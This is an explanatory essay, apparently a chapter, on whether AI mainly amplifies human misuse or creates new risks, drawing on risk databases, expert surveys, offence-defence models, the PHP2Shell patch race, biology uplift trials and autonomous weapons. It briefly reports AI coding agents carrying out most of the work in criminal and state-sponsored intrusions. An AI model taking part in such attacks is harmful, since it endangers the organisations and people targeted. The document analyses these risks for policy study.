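An employer buys software that does an accounts clerk's work for less money, and the clerk loses the job. The developer meant to sell the software, the employer meant to save money, and the software works, so the harm is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the displacement of labour among their structural examples. One could object that the employer knew the clerk would lose the job. The test relies on a distinction between what people aim at and what they merely foresee, and anyone who rejects that distinction will call the loss intended.

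The clerk's lost job also shows that an unintended harm need not be new. The tomato harvester put farm workers out of work in much the same way half a century ago. Strictly, the new-risk view requires only dangers that human intentions don't explain, and the lost job is one. But the word "new" means much less if it covers a harm as old as machinery, and a defender of the amplification view can fairly ask what AI has added. The answer would have to be about scale or speed, which the test doesn't measure.

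Negligence is also hard to classify. Uber's engineers meant the car to drive smoothly and hit nobody. If it had done so, nobody would have died, so the test classes the crash as an accident and leaves out the competitive pressure, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained. Readers of a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, discussed the same difficulty ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). One suggested that negligence lies between accident and misuse and might account for most of the danger. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, commented that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

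### Counting risks and incidents

The amplification view would have some support if most AI risks had a human wrongdoer behind them. The largest attempt at a count is the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 entries from 74 published classifications of AI risks and were able to code 1,480 by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, while 21 per cent arose from the two together or had no clear source. (Rounding takes the total to 101.) They classed 35 per cent as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and the rest as unspecified.

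The team coded each risk as its source presented it, so the 42 and 38 per cent shares describe how people write about AI and shouldn't be read as slight support for the new-risk view. The shares also change as the collection grows. The first version attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI and 34 per cent to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. After the team expanded the collection from 43 documents to 65, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reported 41 per cent for AI and 39 per cent for humans in *The AI Risk Repository*, an updated version of their earlier paper.

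The labels don't match the dispute well either. "Human" covers an engineer who innocently chooses poor training data, according to the AI Incident Database's guide to the same categories. "Intentional" means that the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which arguably fits the clerk's lost job. Every entry also counts once, so the risk of a chatbot swearing counts as much as the risk of a pandemic. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Only 7 per cent of the documents cover risks from AI systems interacting with one another, for example, but that doesn't mean those risks are small.

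Reports of actual incidents come closer to measuring harm done. The AI Incident Database collects these reports from the public and specialists, and a language model has sorted them into the MIT categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*, the model tagged about half as intentional, and the largest group involved malicious actors, mostly committing fraud. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans, according to the Initiative's *Incident timeline*. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images or sound. They traced most incidents to problems in how people used the systems, and found that most harmed someone other than the user.

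This is better evidence for the amplification view than anything in the repository, but it needs careful interpretation. In an older set of 988 incidents, the classifier labelled 699 as caused by AI and 416 as intentional. Only 572 were not labelled intentional, so at least 127 must have been labelled both. Many of these may be cases like faked videos, which software makes at a person's request, and the amplification view would attribute them to the person. Reporting is also voluntary and favours harms with a date and a visible victim. People report faked videos of politicians, but they rarely report a firm hiring one fewer clerk, and they can't report catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

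### What 272 experts expect

Estimates of future severity have to rest on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The researchers questioned the experts anonymously over three rounds, showed them one another's answers and reasons, and let them revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

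The experts considered the repository's 24 kinds of risk and rated the severity of those they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new precautions, and once assuming that they take practical, affordable ones. These were the five most severe risks without new precautions:

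| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Of these, only weapons and cyberattacks require, by definition, a person who uses AI against others. Competitive dynamics is a structural risk in which developers racing each other release unsafe systems. False information covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own category. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a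 bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. An expert who fears that risk most could therefore think either that AI mainly amplifies human intentions or that it creates new risks.

Misuse had a larger lead when all the experts, whatever their speciality, named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1 per cent).

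The order of the top five means little, since their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The probabilities may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do. An event can also meet the financial threshold for a catastrophe without killing anyone. The percentages can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with past cases to go by, such as cybercrime.

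## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Andreessen accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he sees "no question" that it will leave the world much safer than it is today. His argument in the essay for a16z runs roughly as follows:

- Harmful uses of AI are already crimes, which the state can prevent or punish.
- Defenders get the same AI as attackers.
- Defenders have more people and money to put behind it.
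- Therefore a world with AI will be safer than a world without it.

Andreessen's argument depends on defenders having more resources than attackers, because if both sides had equal resources and the same tools, there would be no reason to expect an improvement. He never says outright that defenders have more. He only mentions the many smart people who already work on defence, and suggests that everyone now trying to restrict AI should join them.

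### Whom the law can deter

A law against hacking puts some hackers in prison, lets the police step in while others are still preparing, and deters others from trying. Deterrence depends mostly on the odds of arrest. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) concluded that the certainty of capture deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence.

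A fraudster who faces five years in prison but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of conviction has an expected sentence of less than two days. Doubling the penalty would add less than two more days, while raising the chance of conviction to 1 in 10 would bring the expected sentence to six months.

Attackers on the internet often have little chance of being punished, because they can work from a country that won't extradite them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and a decade later none of them had stood trial. Such officers have little reason to fear the law, since they follow their own government's orders.

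Identifying the attacker can be just as hard in biology. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The threat of punishment also does little to deter attackers who expect to die, and punishing an attacker after a large enough catastrophe would do little good for anyone else.

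AI could make arrests more likely. Someone who plans a crime with a company's chatbot leaves a record with the company, unlike someone who uses library books. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in five cases scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked these conversations even though no law required it to. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record with anyone.

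So criminal law reduces the number of attackers, which helps a great deal against ordinary fraud. It helps least against hostile states and people with nothing to lose. Andreessen's argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about tools and resources.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Scholars of war often express it as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence, defence has the advantage. Castle walls raised this ratio, and cannon later lowered it.

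The balance between attackers and defenders may shift even if both improve equally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) shows why, using simple mathematical models of a land invasion and a cyberattack through software flaws. In both models, as the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. When two armies are small, for example, the defender can't cover the whole border, and larger forces help the invader exploit the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

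In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search separately, and each has the same probability *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws they found and the defender missed. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these.

With weak tools, when *p* is 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has missed 9 of them. At 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has missed 25 of them. At 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has missed only 9 of them. If AI moves both sides from 0.1 to 0.5, security gets much worse. If it moves them on to 0.9, security returns to its original level, and beyond that the defender is better off than at the start.

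This theoretical result supports optimism, but it assumes that a fix protects every system at once. In practice, the defender publishes a fix and each computer's owner has to install it. Suppose only 60 per cent of systems receive any given fix. The average system is then open to the flaws the defender missed, plus 40 per cent of those both sides found.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker finds | Defender missed | Open on the average system |
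|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 41.4 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

When *p* is 0.9, the number of usable flaws is now about 41 instead of 9. The late swing towards defence almost disappears, because even a defender who finds every flaw leaves 40 open on the average system. If *a* is the share of systems that install each fix, the average system has 100 × *p* × (1 − *ap*) open flaws. When *a* is one half or less, this number never falls as the tools improve.

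Real security differs from the example in ways that can help either side. Two sides using the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. If they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker at 0.9 knows of none that the defender missed, but can still exploit 36 unrepaired flaws in an average system. New flaws also keep appearing as programmers, and now AI systems, write more code. And an attacker may need only one flaw. Even at 0.99, with instant and universal repair, the attacker has roughly a 63 per cent chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender missed.

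### Who gets the better tools first

Defenders and attackers may have unequal tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender finds each with probability 0.9 and the attacker with probability 0.5. On average, the attacker finds only 5 flaws that the defender misses. But if owners install 60 per cent of fixes, the average system is open to 23 flaws the attacker knows about, because 18 of the flaws that both sides found remain unpatched.

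*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to expect the largest developers to reach each dangerous capability first. Better chips and methods keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training one image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach any given level of capability, but it also lets those who spend the most go further than before. The largest developers could use their head start to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

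This is a better argument for defence than Andreessen's because it explains how greater resources turn into protection. It is still a theoretical model, and Pilz and colleagues name conditions under which the head start shrinks. If performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving when they reach it, and others catch up. In the example above, the ceiling is finding every flaw. Developers can also give the head start away by publishing a model's parameters. A head start also helps little if the leaders don't use it, or if the people who must act on their warnings are short of time.

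### The record in computer security

Attackers and defenders were both using AI in earnest by 2025. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same agent against about thirty targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and the agent sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

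Defenders had successes in the same months. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google said there were already signs that attackers knew of the flaw, but that Big Sleep found it before they could use it. In August the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

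Counting known cases of AI use in attack and defence won't show which side is ahead. AI companies can see only the attackers they catch using their own models, and a flaw fixed in time leaves no victim to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, reports growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, but describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

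### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In one case, attackers and defenders were racing to find the same flaws. PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency repairs for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, either flaw would let someone without a password run their own code on another person's server.

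People had known about one of the flaws for two years, since an outside audit found it in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. But nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every proposed fix threatened to break something else. The few engineers who understood that part of PHP had other duties, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

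AI made the flaw look more serious. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks, and that a review by AI companies in August finally alarmed the maintainers. The maintainers quietly prepared fixes with the largest web hosts so that most of the internet's server space would be protected before the public, including criminals, learned of the flaw.

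Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker infers that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details then leaked before the planned announcement, and the maintainers had to publish early.

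Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since the alarm in August came about two months before the first recorded attack. However, the 2024 auditors had already discovered the older flaw, and AI then showed that it was dangerous. The lead over attackers was roughly the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe. Defenders used nearly all of it to prepare repairs, and a few attackers still struck before the repairs were available.

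The hardest part came after the release, when companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, so their users can install the fix only after moving to a newer version.

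Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied within hours, but very few seem to have succeeded. Whittaker reported that there had been no wave of mass break-ins by 30 October. He credited the months of quiet preparation and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins can't settle that question, because we would expect the same result if the threat had been a false alarm or if it had been real and people had responded in time.

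The case complicates the claim that defenders have more resources. Defenders had more in total, since Amazon, Google and several governments were all on the same side, but the PHP security team had to decide what to repair and how. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency, describes the team as "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors". A member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. AI can produce reports much faster than such a team can check them. Whittaker notes that reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share for software they depend on.

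Money could fix much of this software problem, and the amount needed would be small compared with the cost of taking hundreds of websites offline. Optimists can therefore argue that the problem comes from neglect, which AI has at least made visible. That seems right, but a safer world would then depend on somebody paying for the fixes.

### Why biology is different

A software repair can reach millions of computers within days, because copying it costs nothing. Defences against disease take far longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States began vaccinating people outside trials that December, a record speed, and most of the world waited longer. Testing, manufacturing and injecting took nearly all of that time. A better AI system could have improved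 the design without bringing the first injection much closer.

In terms of the earlier example, nobody has installed the repair for most of a year while the disease spreads. Nor can anyone isolate the whole population in the meantime, as they might take computers offline, although lockdowns were an attempt. Pilz and colleagues therefore single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attackers, where even defenders with superior AI might not be able to protect people.

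Some defences do not depend on knowing the disease in advance. Cleaner indoor air, stockpiles of good masks and early-warning systems that test sewage would help against many germs. AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing. But somebody has to pay for these defences and build them before an attack, without knowing whether one will ever come.

Attackers also have to work in the physical world, which slows them down. Living material behaves unpredictably, experiments fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, and much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. How much the need for tacit knowledge still protects against attacks depends on how far AI can replace practice, which researchers have begun to measure.

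### Trials of AI help in biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. According to the same post, a laboratory trial was run because it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results at the bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial of work done entirely on a computer by people who knew little biology. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, participants with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according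 to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This is a very large effect, but its exact size is uncertain because there were few participants.

The laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found something quite different. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in for the virus.

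Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance in any of them. It also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

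This is the largest public trial of its kind, and apparently the latest. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, regardless of how the models scored on exams. But it is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

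It is weaker still as evidence about AI in December 2026, because the models are about eighteen months old. Their age matters more in light of *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study that used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to examine why people failed. One task began with choosing materials, a step that needs only a computer, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people tried a combination that could have worked. The original records had suggested that 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded at the bench, the obstacle had seemed to be poor lab technique.

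Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, roughly double the 21 per cent that the original records imply. Some of the people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway, so 41 per cent is more like an upper limit than an estimate. But bad advice from the models evidently caused some of the failure that people had attributed to lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial, which nobody has run yet, could find a larger effect.

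Some specialists already think lack of practice is a poor safeguard. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If so, the trial's low completion rates may be more reassuring than they should be, because they came from a long and demanding sequence of tasks. Jia and colleagues work in biosecurity, as do several of their critics, and neither side can cite many actual attacks.

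A trial with beginners also can't show what AI does for people who already have training. Ivins was a professional, and the five cases that Anthropic reported involved scientists. There are far fewer trained people than beginners, but they need less help and are better able to notice when a model is wrong. Even for beginners, Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help.

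### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Biology could produce a technology that makes attack easy and defence slow, and that lets a handful of people do enormous damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what would follow if such a technology existed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn one yet, but they keep inventing things and can't undo an invention once it is made.

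Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which happen to need rare materials and large industrial plants. Nobody knew this until physicists had done the work. If anyone could have made an equally powerful bomb at home from everyday materials, cities might not have survived for long, even though nearly everyone is peaceful. This would be the most extreme case of the threshold effect.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everybody condemns, and no authority can reliably stop states from doing so. People's motives also vary so much that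 a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them.

A black ball can be disastrous even if nobody intends harm. In another of Bostrom's cases, millions of people each gain a little from an activity whose combined effect is ruinous, like a much worse version of global warming. The hypothesis therefore doesn't favor either side of the dispute over human intentions.

Critics object that nobody has identified a black ball, and that a claim about some unspecified future invention is nearly impossible to refute. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The nuclear example supports this modest position fairly well, since physicists did not choose how hard bombs would be to make. But the position doesn't help governments estimate the probability, and they can't spend without limit on every danger they can't rule out.

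Another objection to Bostrom's urn argument is that some inventions protect people. Vaccines made many diseases less dangerous, and AI might produce defences faster than threats. Whether this would prevent a catastrophe depends on which inventions come first and how long the defences take to deploy, which looks slower in biology than in software. The possibility does give people a reason to develop defences first, as Bostrom has long recommended.

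It is also unclear how many people would use a black ball. Most terrorists have political aims that the end of civilisation would not serve, and those who do want mass death are rarely patient or skilled. The usual counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with money, trained scientists and apocalyptic beliefs. It shows that the motive is real, but it killed far fewer people in Tokyo than it hoped to because such attacks are difficult to carry out, and AI might reduce that difficulty.

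The fiercest objections are to the measures that defense might require. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing, close to total surveillance, could stop every individual from using a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Stopping states would take effective global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records them while AI checks the recordings for signs of trouble. Andreessen objects to a much smaller step, having a world government control all computers to contain AI, because "we would not have a society left to protect". Total surveillance would also be very useful to any tyrant who captured the system, so it might itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of abuse, and he describes surveillance as what surviving some black balls would require, without proposing to introduce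 it now.

There are usually many options between leaving everyone alone and watching everyone all the time, such as controls on materials, equipment and services. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, and laboratories can restrict who handles dangerous germs. Gounder finds gaps in the American rules on both DNA orders and risky research, and closing them would not require constant surveillance. These controls work as long as a weapon depends on something that few people sell, as nuclear bombs do. They would not have worked against the homemade nuclear bomb in Bostrom's story, which was made from widely available materials.

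## Whether AI makes war less deadly or more likely

Governments can kill on a much larger scale than criminals and terrorists, and they build their weapons openly instead of having to hide them. Optimists expect AI to reduce that killing. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen predicts that it will lower wartime death rates "dramatically". He argues that leaders make terrible decisions in war because they are under intense pressure and know too little, and that AI advisers would help them avoid mistakes and "unnecessary bloodshed".

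The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that nations at war often kill a lot of people because they want to, not because they lack information. Andreessen and Jacobs are each right about some wars. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected Kyiv to fall within days in February 2022, and an adviser who convinced him otherwise might have prevented more than a million casualties. But a government that wanted to destroy a people could use the same adviser to do it faster.

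Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026) argue in *No Man Left Behind* that a democracy owes it to its soldiers to send machines whenever machines can do the job. They also argue that overwhelming superiority in autonomous weapons would deter China from attacking Taiwan, and they urge the Pentagon to buy drones in bulk, as it buys ammunition. All three work with the team that backs defence companies at the venture capital firm a16z. The firm has invested in Anduril and Shield AI, which make autonomous military aircraft, so it would profit if the Pentagon took their advice.

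Their main example is the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945, which killed or wounded 26,000 Americans. In their retelling, drones map the Japanese tunnels for weeks, an AI system plans the strikes, and tiny drones enter the tunnels to reach the defenders. A small team then lands to take the airfields, instead of the tens of thousands of marines the real invasion needed.

### Deaths per war and the number of wars

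Even if AI makes each war less deadly, it could increase the total number of deaths by making wars more frequent. Suppose ten wars in a decade kill 10,000 people each, or 100,000 in all. If AI cuts the deaths in each war by 40 per cent, the total falls to 60,000. But if the number of wars also rises by more than about 67 per cent, the total exceeds 100,000.

| Fall in deaths per war | Rise in the number of wars that cancels it |
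|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 900% |

The table favours the optimists if the savings are very large, since it is hard to believe that AI would make wars ten times as common. But the savings have to include both sides. About 6,800 Americans died on Iwo Jima and, by Penny and colleagues' count, more than 21,000 Japanese. If machines had saved every American and killed the same number of Japanese, total deaths would have fallen by only about a quarter. (Defenders with no hope of hurting their attackers might surrender sooner, though very few did on Iwo Jima.)

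Averages also hide the fact that a small change in the risk of a very large war could matter more than a big improvement in ordinary ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that besides the ten ordinary wars, each decade carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. Nuclear war then accounts for a million expected deaths per decade, ten times as many as the ordinary wars. Halving the deaths in ordinary wars would save 50,000 people per decade. If the same technology raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 to 1.1 per cent, it would add 100,000 expected deaths.

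### Whether fewer casualties make war easier to authorise

The usual argument that AI will lead to more wars is that elected leaders fear the sight of coffins coming home, and this fear will no longer restrain them if machines do the fighting. Penny and colleagues answer that nobody says Kevlar vests or medical helicopters encourage war. They think it is morally incoherent to let soldiers die to preserve political restraint.

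Their answer is persuasive about what a state owes its soldiers, but the objection is a prediction about what governments will do. Someone can believe that a state should protect its soldiers as well as it can and still expect that protection to make it fight more often.

The comparison with body armour is weak too. Armour and better medicine have made war much more survivable for American soldiers. In *Casualties of War* (2004), the surgeon Atul Gawande reported that 30 per cent of wounded American soldiers died in the Second World War, compared with 10 per cent in Iraq and Afghanistan. But those soldiers were still in danger, so presidents still had to justify sending them. More than 4,000 Americans died in Iraq, and the war became deeply unpopular. A force of only machines might suffer no deaths, so the leader who sent it would have much less to justify.

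The air campaign in Libya in 2011 is a closer comparison. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When that period ran out, the Obama administration told Congress that the law didn't apply. It argued, among other things, that the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. The campaign continued for months. The low risk to soldiers weakened a legal check on war before AI had any significant part in the fighting.

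Survey experiments give the objection some support. Scott Gartner's *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (2008) found that people were less supportive of a war when shown higher or rising casualties. But *Success Matters* (2005), by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, argued that Americans will tolerate many deaths in a war they expect to win. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, tested how drones affect American opinion and concluded that the effects were important but nuanced.

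One experiment could support either side. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians instead. This suggests that many voters care far more about their own soldiers than about foreign civilians, so they might not object to a war that killed only foreigners. But in the same scenario, an army of machines might have spared both the soldiers and the civilians.

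These experiments measure opinions about imaginary wars, not governments' decisions to start real ones. They are also weak evidence about dictatorships, which need less public support. Penny and colleagues describe Russia sending infantry at Avdiivka in "human waves". Fear of casualties restrains such a government less, so replacing its soldiers with machines would probably change its decisions less. The objection therefore applies most to the democracies that Penny and colleagues want to arm. Nobody knows whether wars would increase enough to offset the lives saved.

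### The reluctance to kill

Critics of autonomous weapons also worry that machines lack the resistance to killing that can make soldiers hesitate. S. L. A. Marshall, a combat historian of the Second World War, claimed that this resistance kept as many as 85 per cent of soldiers from ever firing their weapons. Dave Grossman later argued in *On Killing* that modern training works by overcoming it.

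Penny and colleagues reply that Marshall's claim, which they acknowledge is contested, was about riflemen. Politicians and commanders start wars, and they never had to overcome a rifleman's reluctance. President Truman, for example, authorised the bombing of Hiroshima from thousands of miles away.

This is a good answer if the worry is only about who starts wars, but people far below the top can also decide whether a crisis gets worse. In 1983, Soviet computers wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to report an attack, which would probably have led to retaliation. He held back because he had a "funny feeling" and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Luisa Rodriguez recounts the incident in the introduction to her interview with Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the team behind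 the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

Human reluctance can also stop atrocities. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked. But human soldiers had already murdered hundreds of villagers that day. French and Lindsay describe the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that rage and terror lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and that robots could do better. Arkin points to surveys in which military personnel admit to unethical views about the laws of war.

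A robot that reliably refused unlawful orders would improve on most armies. One that reliably obeyed would be worse than an army with a few Thompsons in it. Both would be free of rage, so the moral case for autonomous weapons depends heavily on what the people who build and command them want. (Governments that turn weapons on their own citizens face the same choice, with a stronger motive to prefer obedience.)

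### Whether a temporary lead invites attack

A country that has autonomous weapons when its rival has none might want to attack before the rival catches up. Penny and colleagues respond that only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it used none in war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They conclude that a lead gives a country leverage, which it exercises through threats.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country with a military lead doesn't always attack, but it is a poor guide to how often one will. The only two nuclear attacks in history happened during that monopoly, against a country that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Afterwards the United States had few bombs, only about a dozen in 1947, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe.

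Most importantly, drones are cheap and precise, so they don't produce the same restraint as nuclear weapons. Penny and colleagues write that the bomb kept the peace "by being too costly to use". They also say that a small strike drone costs $400 to $500 and that both sides in Ukraine use such drones all the time.

Other countries have attacked to keep a lead. In 1981 Israel, the only country in the Middle East believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing its own. Israel used no nuclear weapons in the attack, but its lead in them still gave it a reason to attack.

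A better argument for calm applies to one version of this danger, in which a country attacks because its rival is about to build artificial general intelligence. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says such an attack would make sense only if general intelligence brought a sudden jump in power, coming second were worthless, and the attacker knew exactly what to hit and when. He doubts all three assumptions. A government that was even slightly unsure would probably try to catch up before it risked war with a nuclear power.

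Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count each other's tanks and aircraft but can't easily compare software. Two countries could each believe that their own drone swarms were better, and find out who was right only by fighting. But AI could make preparations for an attack easier to spot. In Ukraine, drones reveal troops gathering for an assault, which has helped keep the front lines static. Scharre thinks AI could either increase or decrease the number of wars overall.

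### Speed and human control

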